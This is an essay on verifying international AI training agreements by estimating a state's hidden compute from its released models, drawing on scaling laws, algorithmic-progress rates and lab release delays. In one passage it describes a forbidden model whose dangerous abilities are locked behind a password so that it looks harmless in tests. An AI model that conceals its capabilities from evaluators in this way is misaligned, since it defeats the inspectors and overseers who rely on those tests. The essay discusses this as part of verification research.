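# Withheld and Weakened AI Models: What a State's Released Models Reveal About Its Hidden Computing Power

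## Judging a state's AI program by the models it shows

An international agreement on AI training would limit how much computing power its members may use to build AI models, much as earlier treaties restricted missiles and chemical weapons. Researchers have worked out several ways for states to verify that the others comply. Most start with inspecting chips and data centres, which are bulky and hard to hide. Outsiders could also test the finished models that a state shows, estimate how much computing power it took to train them, and compare that estimate with what the state declared. A model too strong for the declared computing power would suggest hidden training.

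A state can keep its strongest model inside a ministry or release a weaker version of it, so outsiders can measure only what the state chooses to show. Nearly all the evidence on how owners treat their models comes from private companies, which make money by selling access. A state with military reasons for secrecy may behave quite differently, so anyone applying findings about companies to states needs to explain why they should hold.

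### What an agreement would limit

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect a verification system to look for unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. A training run might be unauthorised because it exceeds a ceiling on computation or has no licence. A data centre is unauthorised if it breaks the agreed rules on size, networking or location. The ceiling on computation is usually set in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

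The standard case for limiting computing power ("compute") rather than data or know-how appears in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that gives the Board's views and not necessarily those of the United Nations. Developers cannot do without compute, and large amounts of it take up visible space. Inspectors can count chips, and states can withhold them, which they cannot do with ideas. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

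Counting works best where a state has declared what there is to count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey of possible agreements and ways to verify them, emphasizes this asymmetry. At a declared site, inspectors have a finite list of claims to test, but they have no such list for undeclared activity. A state can show convincingly what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. Nuclear inspectors call these two tasks verifying the correctness and the completeness of a declaration.

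Completeness is the harder of the two, though it helps that computing power depends on physical chips. If a country owns a known number of chips and inspectors have accounted for most of them, only a small hidden program can run on the rest. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make this calculation unreliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways to search for hidden clusters directly, including inspections, satellite images, chain-of-custody records and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could try to evade detection by burying a data centre, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant so that its electricity use does not stand out.

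Testing models is a way to check completeness. It is appealing because a model on public display is itself evidence of the hidden data centre that produced it, even if nobody knows where that data centre is.

### Training compute, and two ways to count it

A modern language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the developer adjusts step by step while the model processes text. The text comes in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes, and for most language models a rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

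training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. It takes about two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. The rule leaves out computation outside the main training run, such as generating practice answers for the model to learn from.

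A second complication is that a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an older, stronger one, a technique known as distillation. The new model then gains ability that its own training compute does not account for. Harack and colleagues think explicit tests for distillation might be very difficult, since the algorithms and the amount of compute can look ordinary. The model registry they describe, a database of facts about each model, could include the compute that went into all earlier models used as inputs.

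Estimates of a program's compute also depend on whether they cover a single run or everything the program does. Harack and colleagues point out that writers use "compute budget" both for the compute used on one project and for all the capacity an actor has over some period. A program might perform 10²⁶ operations in a year but use only a third of them on its largest training run, with the rest going to experiments, failed attempts and the everyday running of finished models. A ceiling on training runs applies to the largest run, while a count of chips relates to the total. A finished model is at best evidence about the runs that produced it, and reveals little about the program's other activity that year. Below, "true compute" means the compute a program actually has or has used, declared or not, and each use of the term needs to be qualified as referring to a run or the total.

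### Measuring ability, and who gets to measure it

Outsiders measure a model's ability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems or software faults to repair, with an agreed scoring method. A single benchmark is a poor measure over long periods, because new models all fail it at first and all pass it a few years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The ECI measures performance, and estimating compute from it is a separate step that introduces its own errors.

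A test result also depends on the tester's effort. The same model can do better with well-chosen instructions, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, more time to work, or further training. Drawing out better performance in these ways is called elicitation. Users often keep finding new abilities for months after a release, and Harack and colleagues conclude that any evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. "Observed capability" here means what outsiders have found in their own tests, not what the owner claims.

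How much testing outsiders can do depends on the access they have, which runs down a ladder:

1. Public open weights. The owner publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can run the model, inspect it and retrain it. Outsiders can count the parameters, which supplies one of the two numbers in the formula. The number of training tokens they still have to take on trust or estimate.
2. Public service. Anyone can send the model questions, but it stays on the owner's machines and its size may be a secret.
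3. Access for selected users, such as approved customers or a government's testers.
4. Internal use only. The owner's staff work with the model, perhaps to write software or to produce training data for its successors. Outsiders see the products of that work, if they see anything.
5. Stored and unused. The model is a file on a disk, which the owner could put to work at any time.

A withheld model is one that its owner uses or stores without offering it to the public. A weakened release is a public model that is less capable than the owner's best version. The owner may intend to deceive, but may also release a smaller version because it costs less to run. Safety measures that make a model refuse certain requests also reduce what outsiders can get out of it. The motive hardly matters for estimating compute, because the test result is too low in any of these cases.

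### From ability back to compute

To judge a state's AI program by a model it shows, outsiders test the model, estimate from the results how much compute was needed to train it, and compare that estimate with what the state declared.

In a hypothetical case, a state declares that its largest training run used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its public model performs as well as foreign models that needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much. Hidden training would explain the gap, but so would distillation from a foreign model, training on the benchmark questions, or better methods.

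Better methods are the most awkward of these explanations because everyone expects them. Algorithmic efficiency improves each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists this among the reasons why a fixed threshold for exempting small data centres goes out of date. If, for illustration, the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, the foreign models' 3 × 10²⁵ would become 10²⁵ after one year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after two. If the state trained its model two years after the foreign ones, a declaration of 5 × 10²⁴ would then look ordinary. The estimator therefore needs the capability boundary, which is the best performance anyone could reach with a given amount of training compute at a given date. The second step uses that boundary to work back from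 a model's performance to the least compute that could have produced it.

At best, a state's released models give a minimum for its compute, which is a value that the true amount cannot be below, given the evidence. Someone who sees a car pass at 140 kilometres an hour knows that it can do at least 140, but she can't learn its top speed by watching, since the driver may never press the pedal to the floor. To find a maximum, she needs other evidence, such as a look at the engine. The minimum can also be wrong. If she doesn't know that the car was going downhill, she will overestimate its engine, and a secret advance in training methods would similarly lead her to overestimate a state's compute.

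An agreement's members would like to know the maximum computing power a state could be hiding, because only a maximum would rule out a large hidden program. Released models could supply one only on the assumption that whoever carried out a large secret training run would eventually release the resulting model. That is plausible for a company with investors to satisfy, but much less so for a defence ministry. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would instead look for hidden computing power through oversight of chip production, tracking of the finished chips, and national intelligence agencies that search for violations.

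### What the surveys of verification methods contain

The three-step inference appears surprisingly rarely in the literature on verification, given how natural it looks. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, none of which involves testing a state's models and calculating the compute behind them. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on the chips themselves, which would report their location or misuse. The closest method to the three-step inference is energy monitoring, which would estimate the number of operations a data centre performs from the electricity it receives. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They leave for future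 work how to check compliance with rules on model evaluations.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not discuss inferring compute from capability either. It lists the size of compute resources and the results of capability evaluations as separate claims that a verification system might confirm, and it does not propose using one to check the other.

Harack and colleagues come closer to the problem of inferring a state's hidden compute from its models' abilities, but they reason in the opposite direction, from known compute to expected ability. They worry that a state could train a forbidden model and lock its dangerous abilities behind a password, so that it looks harmless in every test. One remedy they suggest is to run the state's training algorithm in small experiments on known data. Inspectors could use the results to estimate the algorithm's scaling law, the relation between training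 compute and performance. A large model that performs worse than its scaling law predicts would then be suspect. This method requires far more cooperation than judging a state by its released models, since the algorithm's code may be the most sensitive thing a developer owns.

One part of their discussion bears on the reverse inference. If secret training methods are well ahead of published ones, a state can get more from its compute than outsiders expect. An honest state with such a method would then look as if it were hiding compute, and a state that really was hiding compute could claim to have a better method. Harack and colleagues suggest that third parties could narrow the gap by advancing openly available algorithms. This would also make estimates of compute more trustworthy, but it would spread the ability to build stronger models.

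They do not expect much from outside observation on its own, because products and fielded weapons are visible but most AI development is not. They give methods that need no cooperation a supporting role in checking compliance with rules on training. None of this shows that inferring a state's computing power from its models fails.

There are three views of what a state's released models reveal about its compute. The most cautious is that a demonstrated capability proves the state has at least a certain amount of compute. A more confident view is that released models are close to the best a program has, so they give a fair estimate of its true compute. The sceptical view is that released models set no upper limit on how much compute a state could be hiding, however many of them outsiders test. The disagreement depends on how far ahead withheld models have been, whether outsiders can recognise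 a weakened release, whether a state would rather hide or show its strongest model, and whether inspectors could test unreleased models.

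## The view that a shown capability proves a minimum of compute

The most cautious of the three views rests on the fact that ability requires compute. It holds whatever the owner's motives and however many better models the owner keeps back, because it depends only on the minimum compute needed to achieve a test result. That minimum is the same for a company and a defence ministry unless one of them knows a better way to train, so the argument carries over from companies to states more easily than most evidence about AI developers.

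### From a test result to a minimum

Let f(C, t) be the capability boundary for C operations of training at date t. It rises with C, because a developer with more compute can do at least as well as one with less. It also rises with t, as methods improve. Suppose outsiders test a model at date t and measure a capability K. No model can be better than the boundary allows, so

K ≤ f(C, t)

and, because f rises with C, the same statement read backwards is

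C ≥ f⁻¹(K, t)

where f⁻¹(K, t) is the smallest amount of compute with which anyone could have reached K by that date.

C here is the compute behind one model, so the program's total compute must be at least as large. If the state shows two models that it trained separately from scratch, the total must be at least the sum of their minimums, while the minimum for the largest single run is the higher of the two. Two models built on the same base share most of their compute, so adding their minimums would count the shared part twice.

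Withholding can make the minimum too low but never false. Suppose a state secretly completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows only a small model that needed 10²⁴. Outsiders conclude that it has used at least 10²⁴, which is true, but the secret run alone used 100 times as much. Weakening a released model or testing it with too little effort has the same effect, because both reduce K. A state can make the minimum worthless by showing nothing, but it can't make outsiders overestimate its compute through concealment.

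Outsiders know when they first saw a model, but its owner may have finished training it long before. Since f rises with time, using the later date gives a lower minimum, so this error also makes the estimate too low rather than too high. A state can therefore easily make its computing power look smaller by waiting a year before showing each model.

Errors that make the minimum too high are the dangerous ones, because they would lead an agreement's members to accuse an honest state. The minimum will be too high if outsiders place the boundary too low, if the model was trained on the test questions and K is therefore higher than its real ability, or if C leaves out some of the work that went into K. An owner's false claims of ability don't raise the minimum, because K includes only what outsiders have tested. The usefulness of the minimum depends on the size of the errors that do raise it.

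### Estimating the boundary

Nobody can derive f from theory, so researchers estimate it from models whose training compute they know. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started this line of work with *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers had usually related compute to performance by training a series of models of different sizes by the same recipe, which is expensive. Ruan et al. instead used 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at several sizes. From the models' scores on standard benchmarks, they extracted a few underlying measures of ability. The first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models.

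Within a model family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with a close fit (R² above 0.9). The lines differed between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. A tester who knows a model's family can use that family's line to estimate the model's training compute from its ability. A state's secretive program is its own family with an unknown line, so it is safest to assume that the program is as efficient as the most efficient family seen so far.

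Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate that upper edge directly. They use about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, with scores on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fit a curve that should have 98% of models on or below it at every level of compute. The fitting procedure achieves this by penalising the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing the same distance above one. They prefer the 98% line to the single best score because the best score may come from a lucky or contaminated model, and because it tends to go up simply when more people try. The curve is S-shaped:

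score = y₀ + L × σ(a + s × log₁₀ C), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here y₀ is the curve's lower limit, L is how far it rises above that limit, and a and s set the position and steepness of the rise. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curve reaches 0.83 on IFEval (instruction following), 0.56 on MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects), and 0.54 on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems).

Zhang and colleagues then check whether a curve fitted to one period's models holds for the next period's. Every period after the first is three months long. On four of the six benchmarks, the coverage error stays within 2 percentage points, meaning that between 0% and 4% of the newer models scored above the curve, compared with the intended 2%. Coverage error doesn't measure the error in the predicted score, let alone the error in compute. The test is also mild, since the S-curve's error averaged 2.2 points over all six benchmarks,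 while that of a flat line that ignored compute was only 3.6.

Mathematics is the main exception. When Zhang and colleagues model the boundary by size and date, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rises from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rises only from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models keep a clear advantage. A high mathematics score is therefore poor evidence of a large training run, while broad knowledge seems much harder to achieve with little compute.

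Zhang and colleagues mention reading their curves backwards, from a target score to a range of compute, but they test only the forward direction. Solving the formula for compute shows why the backward direction is harder:

log₁₀ C = [ln((K − y₀) / (y₀ + L − K)) − a] / s

Where scores hardly respond to compute, dividing by s turns a small error in K into a very large error in C. The same happens near the ceiling, as K approaches y₀ + L. On data for leading commercial models, Zhang and colleagues find no visible gain from extra compute on MATH Level 5, so a score on that test can hardly be used to estimate compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, still rise clearly with compute.

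Zhang and colleagues also describe a model on which the method would have failed. An adapted version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.83 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next-best adaptation of the same base model scored 0.36. Since the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.70 on that benchmark, the backward calculation would assign the model more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of that size would need over 160 trillion tokens of text to use that much. They do not establish the cause but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possibilities. An agreement's testers would at least need several benchmarks and questions that the state has never seen.

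### How well the backward calculation works in practice

Epoch AI has already made this kind of inference for companies that don't disclose their compute. In 2025 it compiled a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It took the lowest benchmark scores among models known to exceed that threshold, including the original GPT-4, and looked for other models that matched or beat them. It put 33 models above the threshold and identified another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. An inspectorate using this method to enforce a legal limit would have to decide how to treat such uncertain cases.

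Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models without published details, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve relating score to compute, using models with known compute. It then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute the same way. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

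That is impressively close for a best guess, but a minimum must not exceed the true value. Of the seven left-out estimates that Epoch lists, five were too high. The worst was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. Had its developer declared the true figure under an agreement, testers who treated the estimate as a minimum would have accused it of hiding more than three-quarters of its compute. Dividing every estimate by five, the top of the error range, would have given a true minimum in all seven cases, though only just for DeepSeek-V2. After that correction, the method can still expose a state that understates its largest run tenfold, but it would miss one that understates it by half.

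The calibration is also less reliable for the strongest models, which matter most for an agreement, because their developers seldom publish training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, sorts compute figures into three classes, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It places GPT-4 in the least certain class because the figure rests on second-hand reports. Epoch also warns against using estimates derived from benchmarks to study how benchmarks relate to compute, since that would be circular. An inspectorate would have to follow the same rule, which would leave it with few reference models at the top of the range. An agreement could give testers better reference points than Epoch has by requiring members to report the compute of their declared models.

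Epoch declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model released later than the ones it had estimated this way. Training methods had improved by then, so a compute estimate based on the model's scores would probably have been too high.

### How fast the minimum shrinks

That decision points to the largest uncertainty in the whole argument. The boundary moves every year, and researchers disagree widely about how fast.

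The lowest estimate in common use is that the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4.

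Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a central estimate of 6. They describe a model's overall ability, on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, as

ability = k × ln(training compute) + q

where q stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. They obtain k, the return on extra compute, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. With k known, they can work out q for every other model and see how it changes. Among the most capable models q rose by 0.297 a year and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), about 6. If they follow the models with the highest q instead, the factor is about 9. That second figure suits a minimum better, since the capability boundary is about the best methods available and the most capable models do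 not always have them.

Both numbers are very uncertain. The two older Llama generations imply reductions by factors of 4 and 5 a year among the most capable models, and the newest implies a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 for their central estimate.

Under their formula, a small error in measured ability also changes the minimum substantially. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, an ECI score of 162.5, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the same index, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so three ECI points are worth about 0.13 units. Dividing by k gives a factor of roughly two in compute, not counting any uncertainty in k itself.

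The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, the post identifies the first model to reach it and the later models that matched it with less and less compute, then measures how quickly the compute falls. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives almost 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimates 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

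Commenters objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that the method's results vary absurdly from one capability level to another. At one level, the compute required appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, after a training run that used an unusually large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less about a week later, too soon for training methods to have improved that much. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model trained with a lot of compute, lowered the average factor only to 44 a year and left the median at 16.

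The author also acknowledges that choosing the model with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level biases the selection toward models whose compute has been underestimated. This is a serious flaw when measuring progress, but it matters less when setting a minimum, because underestimates make the minimum too low, and that can't lead to a false accusation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's personal view, surveys the literature and estimates a rate of about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author acknowledges the limits of the evidence and says the guess might change from day to day.

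An example shows how much the minimum depends on the rate at which compute requirements fall. Suppose a developer first reached some level of ability in August 2025 (around the time OpenAI released GPT-5) with a training run that used C₀ of compute. In December 2026, 16 months later, a state shows a model of the same ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, the minimum for the state's model is C₀ / r^(16/12). The last column below assumes that C₀ was 10²⁶ FLOP, which is illustrative and not an estimate for GPT-5.

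| Reduction per year | Where the figure comes from | Minimum after 16 months | If C₀ = 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2024 paper on pre-training | C₀ / 4.3 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | C₀ / 11 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | C₀ / 19 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 16× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | C₀ / 40 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 60× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | C₀ / 235 | 4.3 × 10²³ |

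If the state has declared a largest run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a rate of 3 times a year implies that it hid more than three-quarters of the run. At 16 its declaration looks ordinary, and at 60 it used over ten times as much compute as it needed. The declaration is too low to be true if the rate is below about 9.5, which is uncomfortably close to the best guesses of several people who have studied the question. Members who wanted to be fairly sure before accusing anyone might use 50, the top of the essay's interval. The minimum is then C₀ / 184, and a state could understate its run a hundredfold without being caught.

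The example also assumes that the first developer used no more compute than it needed, so that C₀ lay on the boundary in August 2025. If it used more, as xAI apparently did on Grok 3, every figure in the table is too high.

One annual rate is also unlikely to fit training runs of every size. The essay cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If better methods generally help large runs more, a state confined to small runs would gain less from them than the table suggests, and the minimum for its models should be higher. Those experiments were tiny by current standards, so they are a reason to doubt the single rate but not yet a basis for correcting it.

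Time matters less when a state shows a model soon after somebody else first reached the same level. Even if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, a two-month gap only halves the minimum. A model better than anything seen before would be even stronger evidence, since nobody has found a way to build it with less compute, but testers would have no reference models at that level and would have to extend the curve beyond the data. By contrast, the minimum is of very little use for judging a state whose public models trail the leaders by a year or two.

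### Compute that the curve leaves out

The curves of Zhang and colleagues relate scores to the compute used to pre-train the base model. In post-training, the model then learns to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason through long problems by trial and error. Leaving post-training out did little harm while it used little compute. The MIRI post estimates that for most models it took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, with xAI's Grok 4 as an exception. But a developer that uses a lot of compute for post-training can reach a given score with less pre-training than the curve implies. Testers who relied on the curve would overstate the pre-training run, even if the developer's total compute was as large as they thought. The boundary for an agreement should therefore count all training compute, but hardly any developer publishes its post-training figures, according to Epoch's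 newsletter essay.

Running time is a bigger problem, because more of it can raise a score without extra training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without this reasoning. A commenter noted that the same trained model scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on the index used in the MIRI post. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate compute from the scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued only that each was probably built on a model at least as capable as its maker's earlier flagship, and that the companies had enough hardware for training on that scale.

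Testers can partly address this by giving every model the same limit on running time and fitting the boundary under the same conditions. This is straightforward with open weights, because testers run the model themselves. When they test a public service, they see only the answer and the delay, and the owner could be running many copies of a small model and returning the best attempt. A minimum based on open weights is therefore much more reliable.

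A shown capability also does not prove that the state itself used the compute. If a state copies another developer's weights, the model did require all the compute that the formula gives, but someone else used it. The same is partly true of distillation from a foreign model. In an early case cited in Epoch's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT for 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left out such distilled models where they could identify them, so their rates of 6 and 9 do not account for the compute that distillation saves. For a state that may have learned from foreign models, the minimum applies to all the compute behind its model, at home and abroad, and its own share could be as small as what the copying required.

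## The view that released models are close to the best a program has

A released model gives a safe minimum for what a program can do, but that minimum is often too low to be informative, and most people who follow AI infer more from it. When a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American ones of half a year earlier, the release shows only that China is at most half a year behind. Commentators tend to conclude that it is half a year behind, which assumes that the company has nothing much better in reserve.

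If that assumption held for states, verification would be much easier. Suppose an owner's best hidden model is L months ahead of its best released one, and the leading models improve by g points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The hidden model's score is then about

released score + g × L / 12

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of two and a half months equals about 3 points. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is roughly a factor of two in training compute. If owners withhold only a few months of progress, withheld models distort estimates of their computing power less than uncertainty about their training efficiency does.

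### Why a company would release its best model

A company spends heavily on training and recovers the money from customers, who pay only for models they can use. A leading model also attracts investors and researchers, but less effectively if it is unreleased, because outsiders must then rely on the company's claims about what it can do.

Waiting to release a model now carries a greater risk of being overtaken, because leads are short. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to a 2026 count in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

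OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck doubts that OpenAI could wait that long today. With a new leader every seven weeks, the lead would change about four times in seven months. Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, which makes it hard to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of ability.

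But the turnover at the top is weaker evidence of prompt release than it looks, because the index ranks only released models. If every company held its models back for the same six months, the lead would change just as often. A company that waits longer than its rivals will fall behind in the rankings, but the rankings don't show how long all of them wait.

The prospect of fast imitation can also lead a company to delay releasing a model and use it privately for a while. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance, releases a model built on it, and loses its lead as others work out what it did. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 forum post on AI strategy, predicted that private use would become more common. Companies might earn more by using a model themselves, for instance to trade stocks, than by selling access to it. They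 might also prefer to spend scarce computing power on improving their models rather than on serving customers, and revenue mattered less because investors were giving them so much money. The post also predicted that secrecy would grow as states became more involved.

### How large people think the internal lead is

Buck guesses that the lead is about 2.5 months, meaning that he would value all the private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company as much as knowing today what he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The median view among the company staff he has asked is similar, but he would like someone to do a proper survey.

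The estimate also covers everything useful for making AI go well, not only how far ahead the hidden models are. Buck gives the most weight to how companies train their models to behave and prevent misuse. He thinks staff learn about capabilities only a little sooner than outsiders, since companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them. But he is comparing staff with himself, and he talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks. A foreign inspectorate without such contacts would be further behind.

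Companies' own statements are not much better evidence. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models in the near future*). Willison (2024) quoted the remark on 9 July. By Buck's dating, OpenAI had then been working for more than half a year on the project that became o1, which it released that September and which was much better than earlier models in some areas. Murati may have been right about the finished models, but anyone who relied on her statement would not have expected o1.

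Some people guess that internal models are around six months ahead of released ones. One argument against this is that OpenAI's programmers would have little reason to use a rival's public coding tool if they had models that far ahead. An internal model can be months ahead at one thing, such as competition mathematics, without being the model that staff would choose for everyday work.

It is also unclear whether the delays are getting longer. A commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* questioned whether they were and thought that internal-only periods had, if anything, become shorter. The commenter's main evidence was a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the company had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one seven months before the remark and one three months before. Depending on which he meant, the delay was between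 two and nine months. GPT-4's delay of seven months falls within that range, so the comparison doesn't show a trend in either direction. The commenter added that the gap in ability could grow even if the delay stayed the same, if AI sped up AI research. In the formula above, doubling g doubles the gap.

Even a company that releases every model as fast as it can will have some compute in use that no public model reflects. OpenAI used most of GPT-4's training compute in pre-training, which ended seven months before the model's release. By the time outsiders could test GPT-4, OpenAI could have started a larger run.

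### Reading China's level from its open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, with open weights. *The Game Board has been Flipped* then estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the United States, rather than about two years as had been commonly assumed. The post cautioned that leading American companies tend to keep their best capabilities private, but it made no such allowance for hidden Chinese models. Epoch AI has since found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

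There are decent reasons to take these models as a sign of China's real level. Anyone can test open weights, and DeepSeek says it aims to keep publishing them. A company that is behind and wants users has little to gain from looking weaker than it is. Several competing Chinese companies have also reached similar levels. In Epoch AI's data for April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9. If one of them were withholding a much better model, it could take customers from the others by releasing it.

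However, the same data show that inferring compute from released models can be unreliable. Alibaba released an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, in July 2025, which Epoch estimates took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Two months later Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, only as a service, with an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower, 144.9 against 145.8. If Alibaba had kept it private, outsiders would have been right about the ability of Alibaba's best model but would have underestimated the compute of its largest run by a factor of about three, assuming Epoch's rough figures are correct.

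The differences between companies are much larger. xAI's Grok 4, also released in July 2025, scored 147.4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3-235B. Epoch classes that estimate as speculative. Even if it is several times too high, models of similar ability and age can differ greatly in compute, so a program's compute can't be reliably inferred from a fair estimate of its best model alone.

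### The measured lag of open-weight models

The most careful measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose owners don't release the weights. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

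The four-month lag is based on a lenient standard. If Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in ability was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The lag is also larger on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Each lag is the time from when a closed model first passes a given score on a benchmark to when an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was smallest around the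 release of R1 and has grown since.

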